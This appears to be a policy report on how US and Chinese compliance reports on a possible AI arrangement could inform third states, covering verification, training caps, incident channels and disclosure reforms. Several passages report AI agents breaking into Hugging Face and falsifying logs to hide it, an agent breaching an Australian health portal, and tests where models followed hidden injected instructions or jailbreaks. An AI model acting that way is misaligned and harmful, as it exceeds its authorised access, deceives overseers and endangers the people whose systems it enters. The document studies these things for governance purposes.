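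Suppose that each of two parties has a separate 10% chance of violating the agreement, so the chance that both comply is 81%. If one party publishes reports of the kind in the first example and does not accuse the other, that chance rises to 86%. Even perfect knowledge of the other party could not raise it above 90%, because the publishing party would still have a 10% chance of violating the agreement. If each party published such reports on the other and neither made an accusation, the chance would be 91%, so adding the second party's reports raises the chance more than any improvement to the first party's could. These figures assume that the parties decide separately, but in practice one party's cheating may provoke the other's, and a party that plans a breach has a reason to accuse first.

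### Both parties may prefer silence

Two national reports would tell a third state little if both governments wanted to hide the same problem. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, explain why a government that supports a set of rules may conceal another state's violation. In their model, one state is an enforcer that detects violations, another may break the rules, and a third cannot see what happened and must decide whether to keep complying.

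The enforcer gains from publicizing a violation if the violator will back down under pressure. If the violator will not back down, the enforcer does better to say nothing, because publicity may lead the uninformed state to break the rules as well. That state may feel threatened by the violation, or it may conclude that breaking the rules damages a state's reputation less than it had thought.

Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes, using declassified American documents. They found that the United States concealed what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, and Iraq before 1990. In each, American officials thought the programme was hard to reverse and that other states were likely to follow. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote to President Nixon about Israel in July 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous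 as possession itself". India and Iraq were not American allies, so a wish to protect friends would not explain all five cases.

Carnegie and Carson count confidential talks with other governments and authorised leaks as publicity, so the other eight cases do not imply that Washington publicly reports about 60% of violations. In the South Korean case, American officials quietly consulted countries that might supply nuclear technology and leaked to newspapers, but avoided openly criticising an ally. A third state outside those consultations would have had only the press reports.

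This theory implies that officials are most likely to hide violations that cannot be reversed and that would cause others to react, which are often the violations a third state most needs to know about. Concealment also hurts the enforcer. Because it cannot credibly promise to reveal every violation, other governments may suspect hidden violations where there are none, and may arm themselves in response.

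These cases are an imperfect analogy for a bilateral agreement, because the United States was enforcing a rule on others, whereas a party whose partner cheats is itself a victim and has a stronger motive to object. But it can object in private, as the United States did for more than a year before it publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. It may also decide that an agreement the other side mostly keeps is better than none. If each party knows of a breach by the other, both have something to lose if either goes public. If the parties published only 5% of real violations, the same as the rate of false accusations in the example, silence would leave the probability of a violation unchanged at 10%.

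### An accusation before a withdrawal

A government that wants to leave an agreement has an incentive to accuse the other side of cheating, because that is the best available reason that its public and its allies will accept. Third states should then ask whether the planned withdrawal changed what officials published or what they believed.

Officials may release true findings that they had held back to protect the agreement. If that raised the reporting rate from 60% to 90% while false accusations stayed at 5%, the probability that an accusation is true would rise from 57% to 67%. But if officials also lowered their standard of proof, and false accusations rose to 30%, that probability would fall to 25%. A third state may be unable to tell the two kinds of accusation apart on the day they are published.

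The order of events can help a third state judge whether an accusation was made to justify a policy. The United States published its finding on Russia's missile in July 2014, more than four years before it announced that it would leave the INF Treaty, so the 2018 decision to leave cannot explain the finding. Timing helps less with the alleged Chinese test, because the charge first appeared in a speech defending an American order to resume testing. A third state can also check whether the wording became firmer without new evidence, and whether the accuser offered the other side a way to return to compliance, as an accuser that wants to save the agreement usually will.

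### What a rival's silence is worth

One weakness in the case for joint silence is that great-power rivals spend heavily on watching each other and gain from exposing each other's cheating, so one rival's silence may mean there is nothing to report. If a rival published 90% of the other side's violations, its silence would lower the probability of a violation from 10% to 1.2%.

In a model by Young and colleagues, a source wants its audience to believe a claim but may be penalized if the claim is inaccurate. If the source believes the claim is false, it makes the claim anyway when the penalties are low and keeps quiet when they are high. Silence from a source that wants the claim believed is therefore evidence against the claim. The evidence is stronger if the source is an expert, since an ignorant source may have nothing to say.

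An experiment tested the model on 325 people, who read about a politician ignoring a question on whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a bad sign for the reforms. They drew a stronger conclusion if the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and if the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street. The experiment shows that people reason this way, not that governments behave like the politician, but similar conditions apply to silence between states. For a rival's silence to suggest compliance, the rival must be able to detect a violation, want to expose it, and face some penalty for a false charge.

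The disclosure dilemma adds the further condition that the rival can publish without losing a valuable source. This is the unravelling argument again, with proof of cheating as the good news that the rival would like to release. Philosophers have a similar test for any conclusion based on a missing report. The reader must have good grounds to think that the news would have reached them if it were true. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* discusses this test under the name "epistemic coverage", a notion from Sanford Goldberg.

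Motive is the hardest condition for an outsider to judge, and doubt about it makes silence much less informative. Suppose a third state thinks it equally likely that the rival would publish 90% of violations or, because it wants to protect the agreement, only 5%. Silence then lowers the probability of a violation from 10% to 5.8%. If the third state were sure that the rival would publish 90%, silence would lower it to 1.2%.

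A third state can look for signs of whether a rival that stays silent is sparing the other side. It probably isn't if relations are bad and it is publishing comparable charges about other agreements. Silence during a thaw, or just before a summit that both leaders want, is much weaker evidence of compliance. An explicit finding of compliance from a hostile government is better evidence than silence, because officials have had to examine the question and endorse an answer they may not like. The State Department's findings that Russia was complying with the strategic arms treaties were reassuring for that reason.

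## What could a national report say about a US–China AI arrangement?

A government writing a national report on US–China AI commitments would currently have little to assess, because the two countries have not announced any limits on how they develop AI. They have started a dialogue and promised a channel for warning each other about incidents. One American official has also described an understanding on military AI, but neither side has published it.

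### What the two governments have announced

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group.

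Late that evening the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". The next day China's State Council announced the same dialogue and channel, but called the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the second was for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

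The US and China use different names for the technology because Trump dislikes the term "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "SI", but Beijing kept "AI" in its own text, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about the dialogue in November, Xinhua reported that it was about "artificial intelligence" (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). The difference is harmless while the two sides are only talking, but it could matter in a text that imposes duties, because specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government accused of breaking a duty on "SI" could reply that no such system exists yet.

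The US–China channel for AI incidents is still mostly a plan. The announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

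Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the understanding in several ways. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not, so an official judging compliance would need to know which one the presidents had accepted.

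No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

The White House promised in September that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as 27 November and named Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the September round. Public reports do not make clear whether the November meeting took place. Three days before it was due, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, proposed that the two sides next discuss developers' duties before they release a system,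 which were still only a suggestion.

### Would US law require a report?

The State Department's annual report covers only "agreements or commitments" on arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament, so it could cover a US–China AI arrangement only if the arrangement were an agreement or commitment on one of those subjects.

Informality alone would probably not keep a US–China AI arrangement out of the US report. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 U.S.C. § 2593A*, names the Missile Technology Control Regime, a political commitment, as an example. The State Department has also reported on the nuclear testing moratoria and the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, none of which are treaties.

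It is harder to say whether the subject of an AI arrangement would fall under section 2593a. The section belongs to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which defines arms control as the limitation, inspection or reduction of "armed forces and armaments of all kinds" under international agreement. An understanding that humans must approve military operations fits this definition fairly well, since it restricts how armed forces may act. A cap on training commercial AI models does not, because a data centre is not an armament. Lawyers could answer that the chemical weapons treaty covers civilian factories and nuclear safeguards cover civilian reactors, because both could help to make weapons. That argument would be much stronger if the AI text stated a military purpose, such as preventing AI systems from designing weapons.

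The incident channel lies between the two. The former Arms Control and Disarmament Agency included the 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline in its published collection of arms control agreements, so a communications link can count as arms control. But the hotline existed to prevent nuclear war, whereas the AI channel might mostly carry news of civilian accidents.

On this reading, the law would probably require officials to assess a military AI commitment, but not a cap on civilian training unless the text tied the cap to weapons. The State Department would initially decide what the law requires, and it could include an AI entry voluntarily.

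The reporting requirements would also be weaker for a nonbinding arrangement. The clause on identifying "each and every question" mentions agreements but not commitments, and the rule that keeps unresolved questions in later editions refers back to that clause. Officials could therefore assess China's adherence in general terms, leave out a particular dispute, or mention it one year and drop it the next. The 2014 law on cases that arise between reports applies only to treaties, so it would not cover the arrangement either.

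The officials who know most about the arrangement might not help draft the report either. Bessent's Treasury leads the American side of the dialogue, and the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. The statute does not require the Secretary of State to consult either department.

Congress could settle the question of coverage by ordering a separate report, as it did for the INF Treaty. In December 2014 it gave the President 90 days to submit an unclassified assessment of Russia's violation, including possible verification measures and the state of coordination with allies. It also required briefings every six months until Russia complied. The treaty was already in force and the violation had already been announced, so Congress had a specific reason to act that it does not yet have for AI.

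### Would outsiders see the text?

A third state needs the text of a commitment to properly judge a finding about it. Since September 2023, American law has required the State Department to publish many nonbinding instruments, as well as binding agreements, within 120 days of their taking effect. GAO explains that a nonbinding instrument qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. A written AI arrangement with China should easily meet that standard.

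The procedure could still leave a text unpublished in several ways. The agency that concludes a nonbinding instrument first decides whether it qualifies, and does not need the State Department's permission to conclude it. The department asks every agency each month for such instruments. It then checks, among other things, that all the parties involved in negotiating an instrument agree that it can be public. If those parties include the foreign government, Beijing could object to publication.

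GAO also found that the department missed the 120-day deadline for about half of the agreements and instruments in its sample. The department reported a quarter of the nonbinding instruments to Congress late. A foreign official looking for a text would have to try four web pages that can't be searched together.

If the September announcement counts as an instrument that took effect on 25 September, the 120 days will end on 23 January 2027. But the fact sheet may be the only text, in which case the State Department would have nothing else to publish. The understanding on military AI is even less likely to be published. Classified texts are exempt from publication, and the law also excludes nonbinding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. So even if the Pentagon and its Chinese counterpart turned the understanding into a written protocol,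 third states might never learn its terms.

### What China might publish

China has no known law like section 2593a, so its past statements are the best guide to what it would publish. They tend to describe principles and the mood of the talks. After Shenzhen, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That view is much broader than the military rule Bessent described. The White House had released no readout by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), so other governments could not compare two official accounts of the meeting.

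If the United States accused China of breaking a promise not to let AI run a military operation, China could say that it had never made the promise in those terms. A third state would then have to judge whether China had breached an unwritten commitment that only the United States had described.

If relations became hostile, China would probably publish more. Its commerce ministry's yearly reports on American trade practices show it is willing to set out a detailed case, and it could do the same for AI. Chinese officials would have plenty of public material, including American companies' incident reports, congressional testimony and leaks to the press. American officials writing about Chinese laboratories would depend much more on secret intelligence. China's report might therefore have a higher disclosure level than the American one because public information is easier to collect in the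 United States, not because the Americans had cheated more.

### American tests of Chinese models

The United States already publishes judgments on Chinese AI, and some are unusually easy to check. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, released an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of tests.

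One of CAISI's main security tests measured hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models. When testers used a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

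DeepSeek had released these models with open weights, so anyone could download the numbers that determine how the models behave. The Indonesian or Brazilian government could run the same model on one well-equipped server, repeat the public tests and design others. This part of the evaluation is therefore at level 4 on the disclosure scale. The American half of the comparison is harder to repeat. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders have to test those models through the companies' own services, which the companies can change at any time.

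The US government had a stake in the evaluation's result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as evidence that American AI was ahead. The choice of tests and comparisons can favour one side even if every number is right. When a model's weights are open, a sceptical government can at least run tests of its own choosing.

Bessent's recent accusation is much less useful to outsiders. He told CNBC in November that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks. In the remarks The Straits Times reported, he named neither the models nor the attacks, so the claim is at level 1.

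Even a perfect evaluation shows only how a released model behaves, not whether the developer exceeded a limit on training, concealed an accident or let AI systems do the research. Outsiders would also lose this check if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, just as they lost the New START totals when Russia stopped exchanging data.

### What researchers think is verifiable

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines how states could verify stricter agreements than the present one. It separates the methods a state can use without the other side's permission from those that need access or special hardware. The first group includes satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. A national assessment normally depends on such methods.

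A more ambitious 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considers rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips and describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to overlap, so that a state would have to defeat several to cheat. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

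The same year, Ben Harack and colleagues argued in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, even if they distrusted each other.

Both papers mainly address how the parties could satisfy each other, not how they could assure other states. A monitoring device in a Chinese data centre might convince Washington that China was keeping an agreement, but Brazil might learn nothing from it, because the readings could contain commercial and military secrets that both parties would want to keep confidential. Third states would benefit only if the parties agreed to publish some of the results or let an independent body confirm them.

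### Three duties that a report might have to judge

The duties below are hypothetical. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. Still, a later agreement could plausibly include any of these duties, and each would leave different traces.

| Possible duty | What a rival could observe | What it could publish safely | What a third state could check |
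|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Buildings, power, cooling, chip purchases, released models | Commercial satellite images and estimates of capacity | Whether a site is large enough to break the cap |
| Limits on automated AI research | The same sites, research papers, the pace of new releases, intercepted messages | Public papers and company statements | Very little about work inside a laboratory |
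| Notice of serious incidents | Attacks on its own networks, victims' reports, whether a warning arrived | Times, technical traces of the attack, the date of any warning | Its own computer logs and victims' reports |

### A cap on large training runs

A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model from data. Researchers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations. Suppose the United States and China agreed to keep every run below 10²⁷ operations. The shortest time in which a data centre could reach the cap would be:

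time = cap ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. With its share of cooling and other equipment, it needs about 1.4 kilowatts. An analyst can therefore estimate a site's computing capacity from an estimate of its power supply.

| Power available | Approximate number of chips | Time to reach the cap |
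|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 7,000 | 11 years |
| 100 megawatts | 71,000 | 13 months |
| 1,000 megawatts | 710,000 | 6 weeks |

These figures are rough, and a chip that did twice as much work for the same energy would halve the times. Still, satellite pictures show cooling equipment, substations and power lines, so an outsider could conclude that a 10-megawatt site had not broken the cap by itself in one year. For the 1,000-megawatt site, the same evidence would establish only that a violation was possible. The building would look much the same whether the operator was training one very large model, training several smaller ones or answering questions from millions of customers.

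A rival could look for more specific signs, such as the swings in a site's power demand that can occur when thousands of chips working on one training run pause and restart together. An intelligence service would probably need a sensor near the power supply or access to the grid operator's data to record those swings, and publishing the record would reveal that source. An intercepted message about the run would be equally hard to release. The accusing government could publish its satellite images at level 4 and still have to keep the decisive evidence in a classified annex.

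Counting chips has become less reliable too. The United States knows how many advanced chips it licenses for export to China, but Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the permitted Nvidia chips while China builds up its own supply. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, so a state that watched only Chinese territory would miss a run abroad. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals on 16 November.

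Third states that host such data centres would have their own evidence. They could check customs records and electricity bills, and require operators to identify their largest customers. A host government might know more about one important site than the US or Chinese government did, but this would not help it with sites elsewhere.

Released models provide another check. For a typical language model, a common estimate of the training calculation is:

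operations = 6 × active parameters × units of training text

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and the active ones are those it uses for each piece of text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion units of text. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 300 times below the hypothetical cap. With open weights, outsiders can confirm the number of active parameters, but they have to trust the developer on the amount of training text. The formula also leaves out failed runs and later training by trial and error, which can use a lot of computing power. A developer that had broken the cap could also keep the model secret.

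### Limits on automated AI research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems with little human direction. Governments might want to limit it because each improved system could help build the next, and progress could become too fast for people to supervise. An arrangement might require human approval before an AI system starts a large experiment, or limit the share of a laboratory's computing power that AI systems may control.

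A rival could hardly tell from outside whether a laboratory was keeping either rule. The chips run the same kinds of calculation whether a human or an AI system ordered the experiment. Faster releases of better models might suggest that a laboratory had automated its research, but they could also result from hiring more people or buying more chips. Scientific papers may describe the tools researchers use, though a laboratory breaking an agreement would presumably stop publishing such papers.

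The useful evidence would be experiment records, internal messages or an employee's account from inside a laboratory. The three personnel-based verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose would therefore matter more than satellite pictures. A government would find such evidence very hard to publish. If only 20 people knew how a laboratory approved its experiments, even a vague description could identify the source.

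An American report on this duty would probably resemble the entries on biological weapons. Officials could name a laboratory and show that it was growing, as they did with the Russian institute at Sergiyev Posad, without showing what happened inside. They might well record an adherence concern and repeat it every year, but never publish enough evidence for anyone to resolve it. The rule on human involvement in military decisions would be similarly hard to judge, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer approved an order.

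Definitions would cause further disputes. A human who approves hundreds of AI proposals a day without reading them might satisfy the wording of an agreement but defeat its purpose. Third states could at least examine that problem in advance if they had the agreement's text.

### Notice of serious incidents

A duty to give notice covers the kind of event the planned channel is meant for. In VOA's report, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Under Chan's higher threshold, many break-ins would not require a warning.

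To show that China had broken such a duty, the United States would have to establish that a serious incident had happened, that Chinese officials knew about it, and that they had sent no warning in time. It would know whether a warning had arrived through the channel. If the incident affected American computers, the United States could establish that it had happened and could often publish the technical traces, as companies regularly do after cyberattacks. Proving what Chinese officials knew would be hardest. An accident that never spread beyond a Chinese laboratory might produce no evidence that the United States could see, let alone publish.

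Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government could truthfully say that nobody had told it of any incidents.

The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how difficult it can be to set a time limit for warnings. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report of August 2026. An agreement would have to say whether the time limit starts when an incident happens, when it is discovered or when it is known who caused it.

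Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Governments would have reason to report accidents and conceal attacks. The victim may be unable to tell them apart for some time, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to describe it as an accident.

A third state also has no promise that anyone will warn it. The Medicare incident in Australia, named after the country's public health insurance scheme, is a recent example. The Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August 2026 and told the government on 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and perhaps as many as 40. If Australian officials had known, they could have used that time to close the security gap, preserve their logs and look for other intrusions.

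The US–China channel would not have filled this gap even if it had been working. It is for warnings between Washington and Beijing, and the announcements include no duty to tell the country where the harm occurred. China might have had no evidence of the breach and so nothing to publish. The United States would have been judging an American company's conduct, and that judgment belongs in the self-assessment, the least informative part of its compliance report. The report covering 2026 is due on 15 April 2027, seven months after OpenAI told the Australian government.

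## Which changes would make such reports more useful to third states?

Governments and international bodies have tried versions of all six changes below in other fields. Each addresses a different weakness. For example, a rule that makes accusations more reliable does nothing about violations that both parties prefer to hide.

### A minimum of published evidence

Under this rule, officials could record a violation, or non-adherence to a political commitment, only if they published evidence at level 3 or higher on the disclosure scale, such as a place, a date or a piece of equipment. They would list weaker cases as concerns and state that the public evidence falls below the minimum. The best precedent is the French paper on Khan Sheikhoun, which gave other chemists a list of compounds to look for.

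The rule mainly guards against false accusations. Suppose it led the accuser to report 40% of real violations instead of 60%, and to make false accusations in 1% of cases without a violation instead of 5%. If the chance of a violation was 10% beforehand, an accusation would raise it to 82%, compared with 57% without the rule. Silence would lower it to 6.3%, compared with 4.5% without the rule. A third state would learn more from each accusation and a little less from silence.

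To report a suspected breach of a cap on training runs, officials would have to name the data centre, estimate its power supply and give the date of the suspected run. They could do this with little difficulty, but these details would show only that the site could have been used to break the cap. Officials should therefore also state which part of the accusation the published evidence supports.

Officials would often have to declassify evidence before publishing it in a report. *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the original classification authority can declassify information, as can the Director of National Intelligence after consulting the head of the agency it came from. The director must already concur in the compliance report, so he or she could approve both a finding and the release of its evidence.

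The executive order on classification also lets the head of the originating agency release information when, in "some exceptional cases", the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. But the Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* points out that there is no formal way to raise the question, and that freedom of information requests cannot reach properly classified material. A foreign ministry has even less chance of starting the process.

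The Code of Federal Regulations' *Discretionary declassification* (2010) allows agencies to set up their own programmes for discretionary releases. The State Department could use one to review the evidence for each finding before drafting the public text. Other agencies would need to work quickly, but the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* describes a "segmented" system in which each agency reviews its own information, so one slow agency could delay a finding past the 15 April deadline. The intelligence agencies would probably resist the change most, because losing a source would harm their work.

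### Confidence levels and recorded dissent

A "concern" in the compliance report can mean anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty. American intelligence analysts have to be more precise. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties their words to ranges of probability:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
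| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can be highly confident that the chance of heads is even. An analyst with one unproven informant may think a violation very likely but have low confidence in that estimate. To keep the two apart, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

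The directive also requires analysts to state the assumptions their case depends on, consider other explanations and explain changes from earlier judgments. They must also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The secret 2002 estimate on Iraq recorded a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau, which correctly doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Foreign readers would have had better grounds for doubt if they had known which agency dissented and why.

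Yeaw first said there was "very little possibility" that the 2020 event in China was anything but an explosion, which on this scale would mean a probability of about 95% or more that it was one. He later called it "a probable explosion", which would mean 55–80%. He was speaking as a diplomat and the directive did not bind him, so the change may mean nothing, but other governments could not tell whether it did.

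The directive covers intelligence analysis but not the State Department's report. If the President misses the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send Congress a substitute, which would presumably have to follow the directive and so might express uncertainty better than the original. The Secretary of State could adopt the same rules for the main report without a new law.

In an entry on automated AI research, officials might write that a laboratory had "likely" let AI systems start large experiments without human approval. In a separate sentence, they would say that their confidence was low because the judgment relied on one source, and that one agency disagreed. They should also state separately any legal doubt, such as doubt about what counts as human approval.

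A third state could not simply adopt the American percentage. If American officials first put the chance of a violation at 30% and ended at 70%, their evidence multiplied the odds by about 5.4. A government that started at 10% should reach only 38% on the same evidence. Officials would therefore also need to publish their starting estimate, which they would probably dislike.

Confidence levels have also caused trouble inside the government. The 2007 version of the directive did not define them, and agencies used them inconsistently, according to a research note by the National Intelligence University. The 2015 version lists what confidence may depend on but does not define "high" or "low". Diplomats would resist the change because an accused government would quote every dissent. But the change would expose few sources and would not need China's consent, so it is the easiest of the six to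 adopt.

### Parallel reports with a right of reply

The United States and China could each publish a report on the same day every year, answering the same questions about both countries' conduct. Each would send the other its draft, perhaps 60 days before publication, and print the other's reply in full. The reciprocal trade reports are a partial precedent, though they don't answer a common set of questions. The closest model for the right of reply is GAO, which sends draft audits to the agencies concerned and prints their comments.

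The September announcements show how parallel texts can let anyone quickly find differences between two governments' accounts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as saying "in November 2026". This difference is trivial, but a similar one in a deadline for reporting incidents would matter.

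The main benefit is that neither government would be the only judge of its own conduct. In the earlier example, the chance that both parties were complying was 91% given reports from both, compared with 86% given reports from only one.

To report on its duty to give notice of incidents, each government would list the warnings it had sent and received, with dates. If the United States listed three warnings sent to China and China listed only two received, other governments could ask about the third. Matching lists would show that the channel worked, but not that either side had reported every incident.

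A rule on human control would be harder to cover in such a report. In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Bessent expects the new dialogue to cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each government could at least publish its internal rule, so that outsiders have a text to hold it to.

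Beijing would probably resist. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits "as being a trap". Washington might object too, since Trump, according to VOA, has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Agreed totals that both sides may publish

New START's published totals are the model for an AI arrangement. The two governments could agree to publish the total power supply of their large data centres, the number of training runs above a set size, and the number of warnings sent through the incident channel.

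Such totals would make some cheating easier to detect. Suppose a country declared 5,000 megawatts of AI computing. Using the chip figures given earlier for the training cap, that much computing could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for 45 runs at the cap of 10²⁷. If satellite pictures showed sites with 8,000 megawatts, outsiders could ask the country to explain the extra 3,000.

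Reporting how much computation large training runs used could not prove compliance. If a country said its large runs had used 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, a third of its capacity, the other two-thirds would remain unexplained, which would leave room for secret runs.

Published totals also make it harder for the parties to stay silent together about a breach. To hide a breach that affects the totals, they would have to publish false figures or stop publishing, and outsiders would notice if they stopped. China would be reluctant to take part, since its arms control white paper omits even the size of its nuclear arsenal. AI companies on both sides would object to revealing their capacity to competitors.

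### Technical data for institutes in third states

NORSAR could analyse the signal from Kazakhstan because a network that neither government controlled had recorded it. No such network exists for AI, so outside institutes would depend on the parties or the victims for data. After a serious incident, the United States could give computer logs, copies of the attacking code and a timeline to institutes in countries such as Brazil, Singapore and Norway.

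Those institutes could test whether the published account matched the data and whether the same code had appeared in their own countries. That would help expose false accusations and reduce the effect of secrecy. But computer logs are easier to alter than a seismic record held in several archives, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some logs.

A cryptographic hash would solve part of this problem. It is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the victim published the hash on the day it secured the logs, an institute could later confirm that nobody had edited them since. The hash could not show that the logs were complete or accurate to begin with.

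Companies would resist sharing their logs, because these can contain customers' personal data and reveal open security gaps. They could remove the personal data and close the gaps first. The institutes would need to come from a list fixed in advance, because otherwise the accuser could choose those most likely to agree with it.

### Confidential briefings beyond the allies

The United States briefed its NATO allies on Russia's missile and gave its classified findings on the Ghouta attack to "key international partners". It could also brief governments that host large data centres, have suffered an AI incident, or have the expertise to question the evidence.

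Confidential briefings suit cases where publication would cause harm. In May 2026, Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. If criminals stole such a model, a public report on where it was could help others obtain it. A confidential briefing would let governments prepare without publicizing its location.

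As with Germany's view of Russia's missile, the recipients' agreement would not be corroboration, because one party would have selected the intelligence. Intelligence agencies would worry about leaks, and some non-aligned governments might refuse a briefing to avoid seeming to take sides.

A government would learn more if it heard from both parties. Australia, an American ally, agreed in November 2026 to set up its own AI dialogue with China, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* (2026). Australia could ask Washington and Beijing the same questions about an incident and compare their answers.

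### The case against disclosure

Intelligence officials would object that violators could learn how to hide from evidence standards. The objection is weak for a 1,000-megawatt data centre, which is hard to hide, and much stronger for automated AI research, where the evidence would probably come from an insider. A laboratory that knew the published minimum standard of evidence could avoid producing such evidence by doing its forbidden work in an ordinary commercial data centre, where only an informant could reveal it.

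Officials could exempt cases that depend on human sources, but if they alone decided which cases qualified, they could exempt any weak accusation. A congressional committee could review these decisions. Foreign governments would then have to trust the committee, which would be an improvement only if its members were willing to contradict the administration.

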